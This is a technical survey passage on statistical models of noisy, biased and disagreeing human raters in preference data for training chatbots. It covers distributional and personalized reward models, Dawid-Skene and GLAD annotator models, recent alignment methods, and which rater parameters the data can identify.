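Pooling is safer when raters' personal deviations from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Under mild further conditions, the pooled model then ranks responses by average utility. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution condition because opinions differ much more about one response than about the other. A theorem shows that if raters always choose the response with the higher utility, no method that sees only anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of the average utilities. If one group of such raters came to care twice as much about everything, the averages would change without changing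 the labels. With Bradley-Terry noise, the labels would reflect the change, but we could use that information only if we were right about the form of the noise.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) argues that if one chatbot has to serve everyone, it should maximize the average reward across types of rater. The paper shows that this takes more information about the raters than standard labels contain. Even a little of this information improves the result, and full feedback from every type is enough to learn the best chatbot.

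### Measuring the spread of utilities

A reward model can at least indicate where raters may disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to output a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, with

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)).

Distributional preference learning is Thurstone's law with a separate spread for every item. One test used a public set of comparisons in which some labels say which answer is more helpful and others say which is less harmful. The responses explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two together. The lower figure showed that the combined labels followed two different standards, even though the model was not given that information.

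They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A pooled reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. They also tested a second version of the distributional model, which outputs probabilities for a range of possible utilities. It preferred the harmful answer on 32.1% of the prompts when they scored each answer by the mean of its distribution, but on only 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile instead. With 1st-percentile scoring, the model picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the pooled model.

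A response may have a wide spread because raters disagree about it or because everyone finds it hard to judge, so we can't tell from the spread why labels conflict. We also can't use the model to identify which raters hold which view.

### Learning a rater's taste from a few labels

We need some of a person's labels to predict what that person wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains two networks together. The first, an encoder, reads a handful of pairs that the rater has labelled and outputs a normal distribution over a short vector v, which takes the place of the rater's type. The second computes a reward r(x, y, v) from the prompt x, the response y and a sample of v. Training maximizes the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood minus a penalty for how far the encoder's distribution departs from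 a standard normal. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorizing individual raters. The version in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses the distribution's mean as v when predicting, so the same labels always produce the same vector.

The learned rewards had very different scales for different values of v, which made it hard to train one agent on all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the probability that the rater would prefer the item to a random alternative. This probability is again a Borda count, but it is computed separately for each rater, so it doesn't mix different people's tastes.

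One test of variational preference learning used UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One type of simulated rater always chose the more helpful answer, and the other always chose the more honest one. With the small language model GPT-2, accuracy was 49.8% for the pooled model, 49.6% for distributional preference learning and 74.8% for variational preference learning. With Llama 2, the pooled model scored 47.2% and variational preference learning 76.4%. The pooled scores are near chance because the test excluded pairs on which the two types agreed. With four types of rater, the gain was smaller, from 53.5% to 61.5%.

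In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) ran the same method on newer language models, and these gains largely disappeared. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method predicted correctly. In the pets data, simulated raters compare descriptions of animals.

| Data | Llama model | Pooled | Variational | Swap-guided |
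|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, two types | 3B | 57.5 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Pets, two types | 8B | 60.7 | 75.3 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

On the four-type data, the encoder learned to output the same distribution for every rater, which reduced the model to a pooled one. A constant output brings the penalty to zero, and the reward model can still predict many labels from the text alone. This is called posterior collapse, and it happened on the four-type data at every penalty weight that Kim and Kim tried.

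Their remedy gives each rater an imaginary opposite who reverses all of that rater's labels, like someone with a negative sensitivity. They train the encoder to give each rater and their opposite opposite average vectors, which it can't do if its output is always the same. Together with two changes to the networks, this prevented collapse in every setting they tested. It added four to five percentage points with four types, but only about one with two types. Collapse can't explain the original method's poor result with two types. About 90% of the vector's components still varied between raters at the penalty weight used in the table, so a vector can evidently vary without helping to predict the labels.

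All the raters in these experiments were simulated, and each followed one fixed standard, either a GPT-4 score in the UltraFeedback data or a ranking of four animals in the pets data. Real people may weigh several qualities at once and change their minds between sessions, so the encoder's task would probably be harder.

### Error or minority preference

When a minority of raters consistently disagrees with the rest, Hosseini and colleagues' method, which assumes a single shared reward, would invert the labels of raters who oppose that reward. Poddar and colleagues' method would learn a separate reward for them. Raters with utilities −r make exactly the same choices as raters with utilities r and sensitivity −1, so we can't determine from the labels which treatment is right.

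We can't settle the question from the experiments either, because each group built its answer into its simulation. Hosseini and colleagues simulate adversarial raters who reverse a known true reward, so inverting their labels is bound to help. Poddar and colleagues score each prediction against the simulated rater's own preference, which guarantees that ignoring a minority counts as a mistake.

Treating a minority as mistaken is easiest to justify when the question has a right answer. When Jin and colleagues asked which of two countries has more people, there was no good reason to give a separate ranking to a group that consistently chose the less populous one. Estimating separate types of rater also takes more data, and a flexible model may create a type for people who always click on the left. Even when the preferences are sincere, Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the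 people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

On matters of taste, agreement with the majority is a poor measure of reliability, because the majority view depends on whom the platform hired. Lee and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained on feedback from college students and then used by preschool children. A small child who asks what a star is would want a simpler answer than most of the students would. If a few raters had preferred simple answers, a model that learned to discount those raters would have discarded the labels the children needed most.

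The repeated-question test partly resolves the dispute by identifying raters who contradict themselves at random. Their answers are noisy, and there is no second preference to represent. But a consistent preference does not necessarily deserve weight. Saravanan and colleagues point out that stable disagreement can also come from raters who interpret the task differently, and clearer instructions would be a better response to that than a personalized chatbot.

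The pairs on which the minority disagrees also help distinguish reversed labels from different tastes. A rater who reverses labels will choose gibberish over a clear answer, while people with different tastes usually agree with everyone else about gibberish and disagree only on certain kinds of pairs. In the pets data, both types like birds best and rabbits least, and they differ only on whether dogs are better than cats, which is one pair in six.

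A model with one shared utility function can't represent raters with different tastes, and fitting it makes a difference in taste look like carelessness. Suppose dog lovers have utilities of 3 for birds, 2 for dogs, 1 for cats and 0 for rabbits, and cat lovers have the same utilities with dogs and cats swapped. If we hold the utilities at the dog lovers' values and fit a sensitivity to a cat lover who is just as consistent, we get about 0.67 instead of 1. A platform that dismissed every rater with a sensitivity below 0.7 would dismiss all the cat lovers.

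## Models that give each comparison one true label

Categorical annotator models assume that each comparison has one hidden true label and that each rater has fixed error rates. They have no utilities, so they don't measure how much better one answer is than another. This suits questions with one right answer. If one rater says that 17 × 24 is 408 and another says it is 398, the useful questions are which answer is right and how often each rater makes such errors.

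The approach comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often people make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patients' true condition. In their data, five anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist read every form three times, several weeks apart. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses these data.

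### Guessing labels and error rates in turn

Item i has a true class z_i, which is class t with probability π_t. If the true class is t, rater k reports class c with probability θ_k(t, c). These probabilities form the rater's confusion table, with one row for each true class and one column for each possible answer. Each row sums to 1, so a table for four classes has 12 free numbers. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide to fitting such models in the statistical language Stan, notes that the same mathematics describes medical tests, where the table holds the false positive and false negative rates.

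If we knew the confusion tables, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true class:

P(z_i = t | ratings) ∝ π_t × Π_k θ_k(t, y_ik),

where y_ik is rater k's answer and the product runs over everyone who rated the item. If we knew the true classes, we could fill in the tables by counting. We know neither, so the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm alternates between the two. It can start from the share of votes for each class. It then counts each rater's answers as if those shares were the class probabilities, so an item that is 70% likely to be class 2 adds 0.7 to the counts in row 2 and 0.3 elsewhere. The new tables give new class probabilities, and the cycle repeats until nothing changes. Dawid and Skene call this method "slow but sure". It never lowers the likelihood, although it can stop at a local maximum.

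With few ratings, the algorithm often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable. Pullin and colleagues avoid this with a prior equivalent to roughly eight imaginary ratings in each row of the table, 60% of them correct.

The product in the formula relies on the strong assumption that raters make their mistakes independently, given the true class. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds the assumption that a rater's answer depends on the item only through its true class. A rater is therefore equally likely to mislabel an ambiguous item and a clear one in the same class.

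### Each pair as an item

To apply the model to comparisons, we treat each pair as an item with two classes, "the first is better" and "the second is better", so the confusion table has two rows. If "first" means the response on the left, the table can describe a side bias. For example, a rater might pick the left response 95% of the time when it is better and 30% of the time when it is worse. If a rater makes both kinds of error at the same rate, a single accuracy a_k replaces the table. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) uses this version, known as the one-coin model, to infer image labels.

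Suppose a rater with accuracy 0.9 prefers X, two raters with accuracy 0.6 prefer Y, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The three labels have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if X is truly better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if Y is. So X is better with probability

0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8,

although it lost the vote. In log-odds, the accurate rater's vote is worth log 9 = 2.20 and each of the others log 1.5 = 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker raters to outvote the better one. Over many pairs, a majority vote among these three would be right 79% of the time, while following the best rater would be right 90% of the time. At the next step of the algorithm, this pair counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the others.

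The accuracies come from how often raters agree. Two raters with accuracies a and a′ agree with probability A, where

2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2a′ − 1).

Here the best rater agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. These three agreement rates give (2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, where a is the best rater's accuracy, so a = 0.9 assuming the raters are right more often than wrong. This calculation requires raters to label the same pairs. If every pair has just one label and either answer is equally likely to be true, each label is a fair coin toss whatever the rater's accuracy, so the data contain no information about the raters.

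### What changes without utilities

| | Utility models | Categorical annotator models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for a pair | Size of the utility gap | Probability that each response is the true winner |
| A rater's error rate | Usually falls as the gap widens | The same on every pair |
| What A against B and B against C imply about A against C | The gaps add up | Nothing, apart from better estimates of the raters |
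| Cycles | Only in the noisy labels | Possible in the true labels |
| Unknowns for 10 items, all pairs compared | 9 gaps | 45 labels |
| Labels needed on a pair | None, if other pairs link the items | Several, with at least two on many pairs to learn about the raters |

The first row matters most for preferences. Suppose 100 raters with accuracy 0.8 judge a pair and 60 of them choose X. Each vote for X multiplies the odds that X is better by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote against divides them by 4, so a lead of 20 votes gives odds of 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. A pair that splits 95 to 5 also gets a nearly certain label, whereas Bradley-Terry would estimate a gap of 0.41 for the 60–40 split and 2.94 for the 95–5 split. A 60–40 split is very unlikely if everyone is right 80% of the time, but the model has no other way to represent a close call.

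These models allow the true labels to form cycles, which can be an advantage. People might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity, and no set of utilities can reproduce all three preferences. But if the labels follow an order, allowing cycles wastes information. Three pairs have eight possible combinations of true labels, two of them cyclic, so a model with even odds on every pair gives any three items a 25% prior chance of forming a cycle.

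### Crowd-BT at very large gaps

Crowd-BT shares features with both families. Its raters report or reverse a label that the utilities generate at random. As the utility gap widens, that label becomes virtually certain to favour the better response, so the rater's chance of picking that response approaches η_k, as Chen and colleagues point out. With η_k = 0.9, the chance is already 89% at a gap of 4. When all gaps are very large, Crowd-BT becomes the one-coin model with a_k = η_k, except that its true labels still come from utilities and so cannot form a cycle.

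### GLAD and item difficulty

A middle position is to keep the true labels but let some items be harder than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed such a model, GLAD, in which rater k labels item i correctly with probability

σ(α_k β_i).

Here α_k is the rater's ability and β_i > 0 measures how easy the item is. As β_i approaches zero, every rater's accuracy approaches chance. A rater with negative α_k is usually wrong. If β_i is the same for every item, GLAD reduces to the one-coin model.

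When applied to comparisons, GLAD is close to the sensitivity model. If we set α_k = γ_k and let β_i be the size of the utility gap, σ(α_k β_i) is exactly the probability that rater k picks the better response. The models then differ only in that GLAD gives every pair its own β_i, and these need not add up across pairs. GLAD can therefore represent close comparisons and cycles, but we still can't infer anything about A against C from labels on A against B and B against C.

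Whitehill and colleagues tested whether modelling difficulty helps, using 1,000 simulated images, half of them hard, and 50 raters who each labelled every image. All the raters labelled easy images perfectly. On hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but with 48 good raters a majority would almost never be wrong, so the ratio was probably 1 to 25.

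The results with 48 bad raters make sense because a model that ignores image difficulty gives good raters too little weight on hard images. Averaged over all images, a bad rater is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%, so the model gives a good rater's vote about three times the weight of a bad rater's. On hard images, a good rater's vote should have about 18 times the weight.

In a test on real photographs, 20 online workers judged whether each of 160 smiles showed genuine enjoyment or was merely social. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 125 photographs, while majority vote agreed with them on 115. Whitehill and colleagues did not run Dawid and Skene's method on these photographs, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from modelling each photograph's difficulty.

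*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends combining labels from several language models that agree poorly by using GLAD if some items are harder than others, and Dawid and Skene if the language models make lopsided errors. But language models trained on similar text may share mistakes, which violates the assumption that raters err independently. If the two weaker raters in the example were copies of one model and always answered alike, the second copy would add no information, and the probability of X should be 0.86 rather than the 0.8 obtained by assuming independence. With six copies, the same assumption would wrongly favor their answer over the better rater's.

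### Annotation models on the same data

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) fitted six models to four language datasets with known answers. On two datasets, the models were about equally accurate. The table shows the accuracy of the inferred labels on the other two. In the first, raters decided whether one sentence follows from another, and each item received ten labels. In the second, players of the online game *Phrase Detectives* classified phrases, for example by whether they introduce something new.

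| Model | Sentences | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| One confusion table for all raters | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Item difficulty, no rater differences | 0.89 | – |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Dawid and Skene, with tables pulled towards the average rater | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| MACE | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Rater tables and item difficulty | 0.93 | – |

MACE assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses according to a personal habit, which makes it the categorical counterpart of FactorBT. Letting raters differ helped on both the sentence and the phrase data. Adding difficulty to the model did not help on the sentences, and the phrase data were too sparse to estimate difficulty, even with a median of seven labels per phrase.

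Pulling raters' tables towards an average usually helps when raters supply few labels. On the smallest data set, this predicted held-out labels much better than plain Dawid and Skene, which had overfitted. It made results worse on the phrases because a handful of very good players supplied most of the labels and many weak players supplied the rest, so the average described neither group.

The phrase data also included seven players who admitted to spamming. Their median accuracy was 55%, which seems good for a task with four classes, but they reached it by nearly always answering "new" when most phrases were new. One player's confusion table had almost the same row for every true class. That player's answers therefore multiply the probability of each class by nearly the same factor, so they barely change the estimate of the true class. Similarly, a rater who always clicks on the left in a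 comparison barely changes the estimate of its true label, provided that the rater's table has been estimated well.

### When every pair has one label

None of these datasets resembles typical chatbot training data, where each response appears in one comparison and that comparison often has one label. Utilities are useful because they link pairs that share a response, and here no pairs do. Fitting a free utility for every response is therefore no better than fitting a free label for every pair. Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum on the order of N log N random comparisons for estimating N separate scores. For 10,000 responses, that is about 92,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, and the training data would have 5,000.

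Reward models avoid this by scoring the text, and categorical models can also use the item's content. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes one method that trains a classifier to predict the label from that content, then adds the classifier to Dawid and Skene's model as an extra rater who has labelled every item. Another method replaces the fixed probability π_t with a prediction for each item.

Suppose that for comparisons we use σ(Δ) as this prediction, with Δ from a reward model. The first response is then the true winner with probability σ(Δ), and a rater with accuracy a_k prefers it with probability

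a_k σ(Δ) + (1 − a_k) σ(−Δ).

This matches Crowd-BT's prediction at any score gap. With one label per pair, the two families can give identical predictions, so only pairs labeled by more than one rater can distinguish them. Suppose the reward model scores two responses equally and two raters with accuracy 0.9 judge them. Under the categorical model, there is still a true winner, which each rater picks 90% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. Under Crowd-BT, each rater's label is a separate coin toss, so they agree 50% of the time. Agreement of 82% is plausible for two proofs when one contains an error that the reward model missed, and 50% is plausible for two equally good poems.

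Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose another way to connect labels when each comparison has only one. The two responses come from different chatbots, A and B, and the method records how often each user prefers A's, so in effect all users label the same pair. If A wins a share μ of careful comparisons, and user k judges carefully a fraction t_k of the time and otherwise guesses, that user prefers A's response with probability 1/2 + t_k(μ − 1/2).

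A user who prefers A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or attentive 20% of the time with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. With 50 labels and μ = 0.6, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.07, while μ is only 0.1 above one half. That is too imprecise to measure any user's attentiveness well, although the error would not change which users look more attentive than others.

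### Two methods for training language models

Two recent methods apply these ideas to chatbot training, and they differ mainly in whether they need several labels per pair. RE-PO, a Crowd-BT method by Cao and colleagues, needs only one. It uses EM, as Dawid and Skene did. It computes the probability w that each label is correct, then moves η_k a tenth of the way towards the average w of rater k's labels in the current batch.

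To use the method with losses other than that of DPO, Cao and colleagues turn any loss L into a probability that the preference is correct:

σ(L(reversed preference) − L(preference)).

For DPO, the difference between the losses is Δ, which recovers the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that if the model's probabilities are already right, and not all equal to one half, the updates of η_k converge to the true value from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. This condition is demanding because the purpose of training is to get those probabilities right.

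With one η for all labels, RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate in all eight combinations of four training losses and two language models, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points. Label smoothing, a simpler remedy that treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight. The largest gain, 7.0 points, came from starting η at 0.9, while starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave gains of only 2.4 to 2.9 points. Cao and colleagues compared these starting values on the same benchmark they used to report the gain, so two or three points is a safer estimate of it.

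*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the categorical model itself. Its method, RGPO, gives each rater a three-by-three confusion table for "A is better", "tie" and "B is better". It infers the most probable true label for each pair, drops the ties and trains on the rest.

A single inferred label doesn't show how close the vote was, so RGPO also weights each pair by how much its raters agree. Each rater's vote counts in proportion to their average accuracy. This is cruder than Bayes' rule. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, it would treat the pair as a 43–57 split in favour of Y, although X is 80% likely to be the true winner. The weights also vary little. With the scaling used in the main experiments, a unanimous pair counts less than twice as much as an evenly split one.

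Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with three training losses, two language models and two sets of human comparisons. RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate in all 12 combinations, and the increase was statistically significant in eight. For a Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref, the rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. The biggest gain, from 28.6% to 40.3%, came where ordinary training had made the model worse.

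Most of the improvement on MultiPref came from the inferred labels. The win rate was 37.5% without the weights but only 35.8% without the inferred labels, which is hardly better than plain DPO. Part of the benefit may come from leaving pairs out. The share of ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29% under RGPO, so the tie category acts as a coarse measure of how close a pair is. Dropping the pairs on which raters felt least confident gave a win rate of only 36.1%.

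The second data set, HelpSteer2, did not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list, from first to sixth, in place of rater identity. The gains there can't show that knowing the raters helps, because one position may include labels from many people. On MultiPref, RE-PO improved the same Llama model by 4.4 points and RGPO improved it by 2.7, but we can't tell from these results which method is better because the two teams trained their models differently.

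### Choosing between the families

The categorical model is the natural choice for factual correctness if several raters judge each pair. The labels should include "tie" or "both wrong" for two answers with the same small error in different places, but otherwise there is no difference in degree to estimate. A utility model is better for tone, clarity or overall helpfulness, because responses differ in these by degree and the model can use the difference between a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split. It is also better when each pair has few labels but items appear in several comparisons, or when we need scores for responses that nobody has compared.

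Many chatbot comparisons involve both correctness and writing quality, and the wrong answer may be the better written one. If we ask raters separately which answer is correct and which is better written, we can use a different model for each question.

To check which family of models fits, we can have ten raters judge each pair in a sample and look at how their votes split. If every rater were right 80% of the time on every pair, most splits would be near 8 to 2, and fewer than 3% of pairs would split 5 to 5. Pairs of equally good responses would split 5 to 5 about a quarter of the time. A sample with many even splits and many unanimous ones suggests that some pairs are closer in quality than others, because fixed error rates can't produce that mix.

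## What the data cannot determine

A parameter is identifiable if unlimited labels from the model would determine its value. Several rater parameters are not identifiable, because different values can give every choice the same probability. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves these probabilities unchanged, but it never changes which response has the higher utility. Rater parameters allow three more changes that preserve every probability, and two of them can give the worse response the higher utility.

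Suppose answer A is 200 words longer than answer B, and each rater has a sensitivity γ_k and a bias of b_k per 100 words:

P(rater k prefers A) = σ(γ_k Δ + 2b_k).

Every row of the table gives rater 1 an 80% chance of preferring A and rater 2 a 67% chance.

| Change | Δ | γ₁ | γ₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Double all utilities | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
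| Reverse all utilities | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Count length as quality | 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Count more of the liking for length as bias | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In the third and fifth rows, B is the better answer. The same changes work on all pairs at once, so labels on other pairs would not help.

### The unit of utility

If we multiply every utility by a positive constant a and divide every sensitivity by a, the product stays the same:

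(γ_k/a)(aΔ) = γ_k Δ.

We can fix the unit by setting one rater's sensitivity to 1. Xu and colleagues instead make the logarithms of the sensitivities sum to zero, and Shejole and colleagues give the utilities a root mean square of 1. Within one data set, all three choices give the same ranking, the same ratios between utility gaps and the same ratios between sensitivities.

Comparing two data sets is riskier. Suppose a developer fits last year's and this year's labels separately, setting the average log-sensitivity to zero each time, and the gap between two chatbots falls from 1.2 to 0.8. The chatbots may have become more alike, or this year's raters may be a third less sensitive. Setting both averages to zero assumes that the two groups of raters are equally sensitive on average. Fixing the sensitivity of one rater who worked in both years assumes only that this rater's sensitivity hasn't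 changed, but if the rater is nearly random, their sensitivity is uncertain, and that makes every utility uncertain too. Fixing the spread of the utilities assumes that both sets of responses are equally varied.

Averaging logarithms also lets a nearly random rater substantially change the other estimates. The least sensitive of Xu and colleagues' eight AI raters had an estimated sensitivity of 0.046. If that estimate had been a tenth as large, the convention would have raised the other seven sensitivities by about 33% and shrunk every utility gap by 25%, even with the other raters' labels unchanged.

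In principle, Crowd-BT avoids this ambiguity because rater k's agreement probability η_k scales the choice curve rather than the score gap Δ. But on close pairs the choice probability is roughly 1/2 + (2η_k − 1)Δ/4, so doubling every gap and halving every 2η_k − 1 changes almost nothing. We therefore need some pairs with large gaps to fix the scale of the scores.

### Strong preferences and precise judgments

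The data also can't separate how much a rater cares from how precisely they judge. Fiebig and colleagues pointed out for consumers that both have the same effect on choices. This doesn't matter if we want only that rater's ranking, but it does when one chatbot has to serve two people who want different things.

Suppose rater 1 picks A over B 88% of the time, a log-odds of 2, and rater 2 picks B over A 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1. If both have the same noise, rater 1 gains more from A than rater 2 loses, so A has the higher average utility. If rater 2's noise is three times as large as rater 1's, rater 2's utility gap is 3 on the scale where rater 1's is 2, so B has the higher average. The labels are identical in both cases, so comparing strength of preference across people needs an added assumption, such as equal noise for everyone.

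Another option is to give everyone's utilities the same spread. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, divide each rater's values by that rater's standard deviation, on the grounds that rescaling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it describes. This holds for one person, but using it to compare people assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake overall. A rater who cares only slightly about the differences then gets as much influence as one who depends on the answers.

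Precision can also vary between pairs for the same rater. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer containing an obvious spelling mistake with a corrected copy, and dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Raters would pick the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so Bradley-Terry estimates a large gap for each. But the spelling mistake hardly matters; it is just easy to see. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the best language model, because that data doesn't show whether fixing the response to one prompt is worth making the response to another slightly worse.

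One proposed remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better response. A study collected more than 25,000 such judgments, which took raters about 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. One rater valued an explanation of data structures at $6.34 more than a response consisting only of a spreadsheet error, while a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" was worth $0.13. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain comparisons. Some of that improvement may come from units, since Bradley-Terry utilities are measured in units of noise rather than money. The raters also never paid. Even real payments would not fully determine whose preference is stronger, because a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one.

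Response time is a clue that is easier to collect. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, but some people are fast at everything. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one rater, and trains the reward model to predict larger gaps for the faster choices. In simulations that gave each group its own speed, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% as many labels. It can show which of a rater's preferences are stronger, but it ignores differences in speed between raters, which might have shown something about who cares more.

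### The direction of utility

The probability of the labels also stays the same if we reverse the sign of every utility and every sensitivity or, in Crowd-BT, reverse the sign of every utility and replace every η_k with 1 − η_k. We can therefore use the labels to divide raters into two opposing camps, but not to determine which camp prefers the better responses.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into behaviour. For any planner, we can define an opposite planner that treats a reward R the way the first would treat −R. The opposite planner with the opposite reward produces the same behaviour. The reversed description takes only a few more words than the original, so preferring simple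 explanations doesn't rule it out. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply.

Xu and colleagues assume that every sensitivity is positive, so no rater systematically prefers worse responses. The weaker assumption that most raters are well-meaning still lets the model find the exceptions and invert their preferences. Either assumption would reverse the ranking if most raters had misread the instructions and picked the worse response each time.

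### When only the unit and the direction are missing

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the sensitivity model's only ambiguities are the zero point, the unit and the direction. Both conditions exclude raters with a sensitivity of zero.

- **Connected responses.** If we draw a line between every two responses that some rater has compared, the lines connect all the responses.
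- **Connected raters.** If we draw a line between every two raters who have both labelled the same pair, counting only pairs with unequal utilities, the lines connect all the raters.

Now suppose utilities r with sensitivities γ_k, and utilities r′ with sensitivities γ_k′, give the same probability to every observed comparison. The theorem states that there are constants a ≠ 0 and b such that

r′ = a r + b for every response, and γ_k′ = γ_k/a for every rater.

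Because σ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities imply that γ_k Δ = γ_k′ Δ′ on every pair that rater k labelled, so Δ′ = a_k Δ on those pairs, where a_k = γ_k/γ_k′. If two raters share a pair whose gap is not zero, they must have the same a_k. By the second condition, all raters therefore share one value, a. By the first, we can add gaps along a path between any two responses, so Δ′ = aΔ for every pair. The constant b sets the zero point, the size of a sets the unit, and the sign of a sets the direction. If we scale the sensitivities so that the largest has absolute value 1, a can only be 1 or −1.

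Responses that connect all the items may still not determine their order. Suppose rater 1 compares only A with B and prefers A with log-odds of 1, while rater 2 compares only B with C and prefers B with log-odds of 1. If both sensitivities are 1, A is better than C by 2. If rater 2's sensitivity is −0.5 instead, C is better than B by 2 and better than A by 1. Because the raters have no pair in common, the data do not determine the scale or direction of one rater's responses relative to the other's.

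Sharing a pair is sufficient to determine the ratio of two raters' sensitivities, but not always necessary. If rater 1 compares A with B and B with C, and rater 2 compares only A with C, rater 1's labels determine the gap between A and C in rater 1's unit. As long as that gap isn't zero, rater 2's log-odds then give the ratio.

The theorem also assumes that all raters share one utility function, so it doesn't cover mixtures of rater types. For such mixtures, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls for rankings of three or more responses.

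Typical chatbot training data meet neither condition, but a reward model can still link the raters through its shared parameters. Suppose the utility is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(y). A rater who labels enough varied pairs determines the product γ_k w. Two raters' products differ only by a factor equal to the ratio of their sensitivities, so the data determine that ratio even if the raters never see the same response. A neural network doesn't guarantee this. Hosseini and colleagues rely on a neural network in their robot experiments, where each rater labels separate pairs, and they state that their theorem doesn't cover this case.

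### Letting the majority choose the direction

Because their method, TriTrust-PBRL, starts with equal sensitivities and a reward of zero, its first training step is a pooled fit. ("PBRL" stands for preference-based reinforcement learning.) A rater's labels on a pair with true gap Δ then pull the reward in the right direction with an average force of

σ(γ_k Δ) − 1/2 ≈ γ_k Δ/4.

If rater k supplies n_k labels, their total influence on the reward is roughly proportional to n_k γ_k, and the reward starts off in the right direction when the sum of these products is positive. Training then raises the sensitivities of raters who agree with the new reward and makes the sensitivities of raters who consistently disagree with it negative, which reinforces the initial direction.

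In their first test, Hosseini and colleagues used 500 simulated stretches of behaviour, called trajectories, and four raters who each labelled 256 separate pairs. Reliable raters had a true sensitivity of 1, random raters 0 and reversed raters −1. A run counted as correct if the correlation between the learned and true rewards was above 0.5. They repeated each setting with 200 random seeds, starting either from zero or from a large random reward, with a typical gap of 1.4.

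| Raters | Correct, large random start | Correct, zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

A fit started at zero always follows the majority, even when the majority is wrong. A large random start sets a direction before any labels are used, and raters who happen to agree with that direction gain influence. But an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time, so this doesn't explain a rate as low as 18%.

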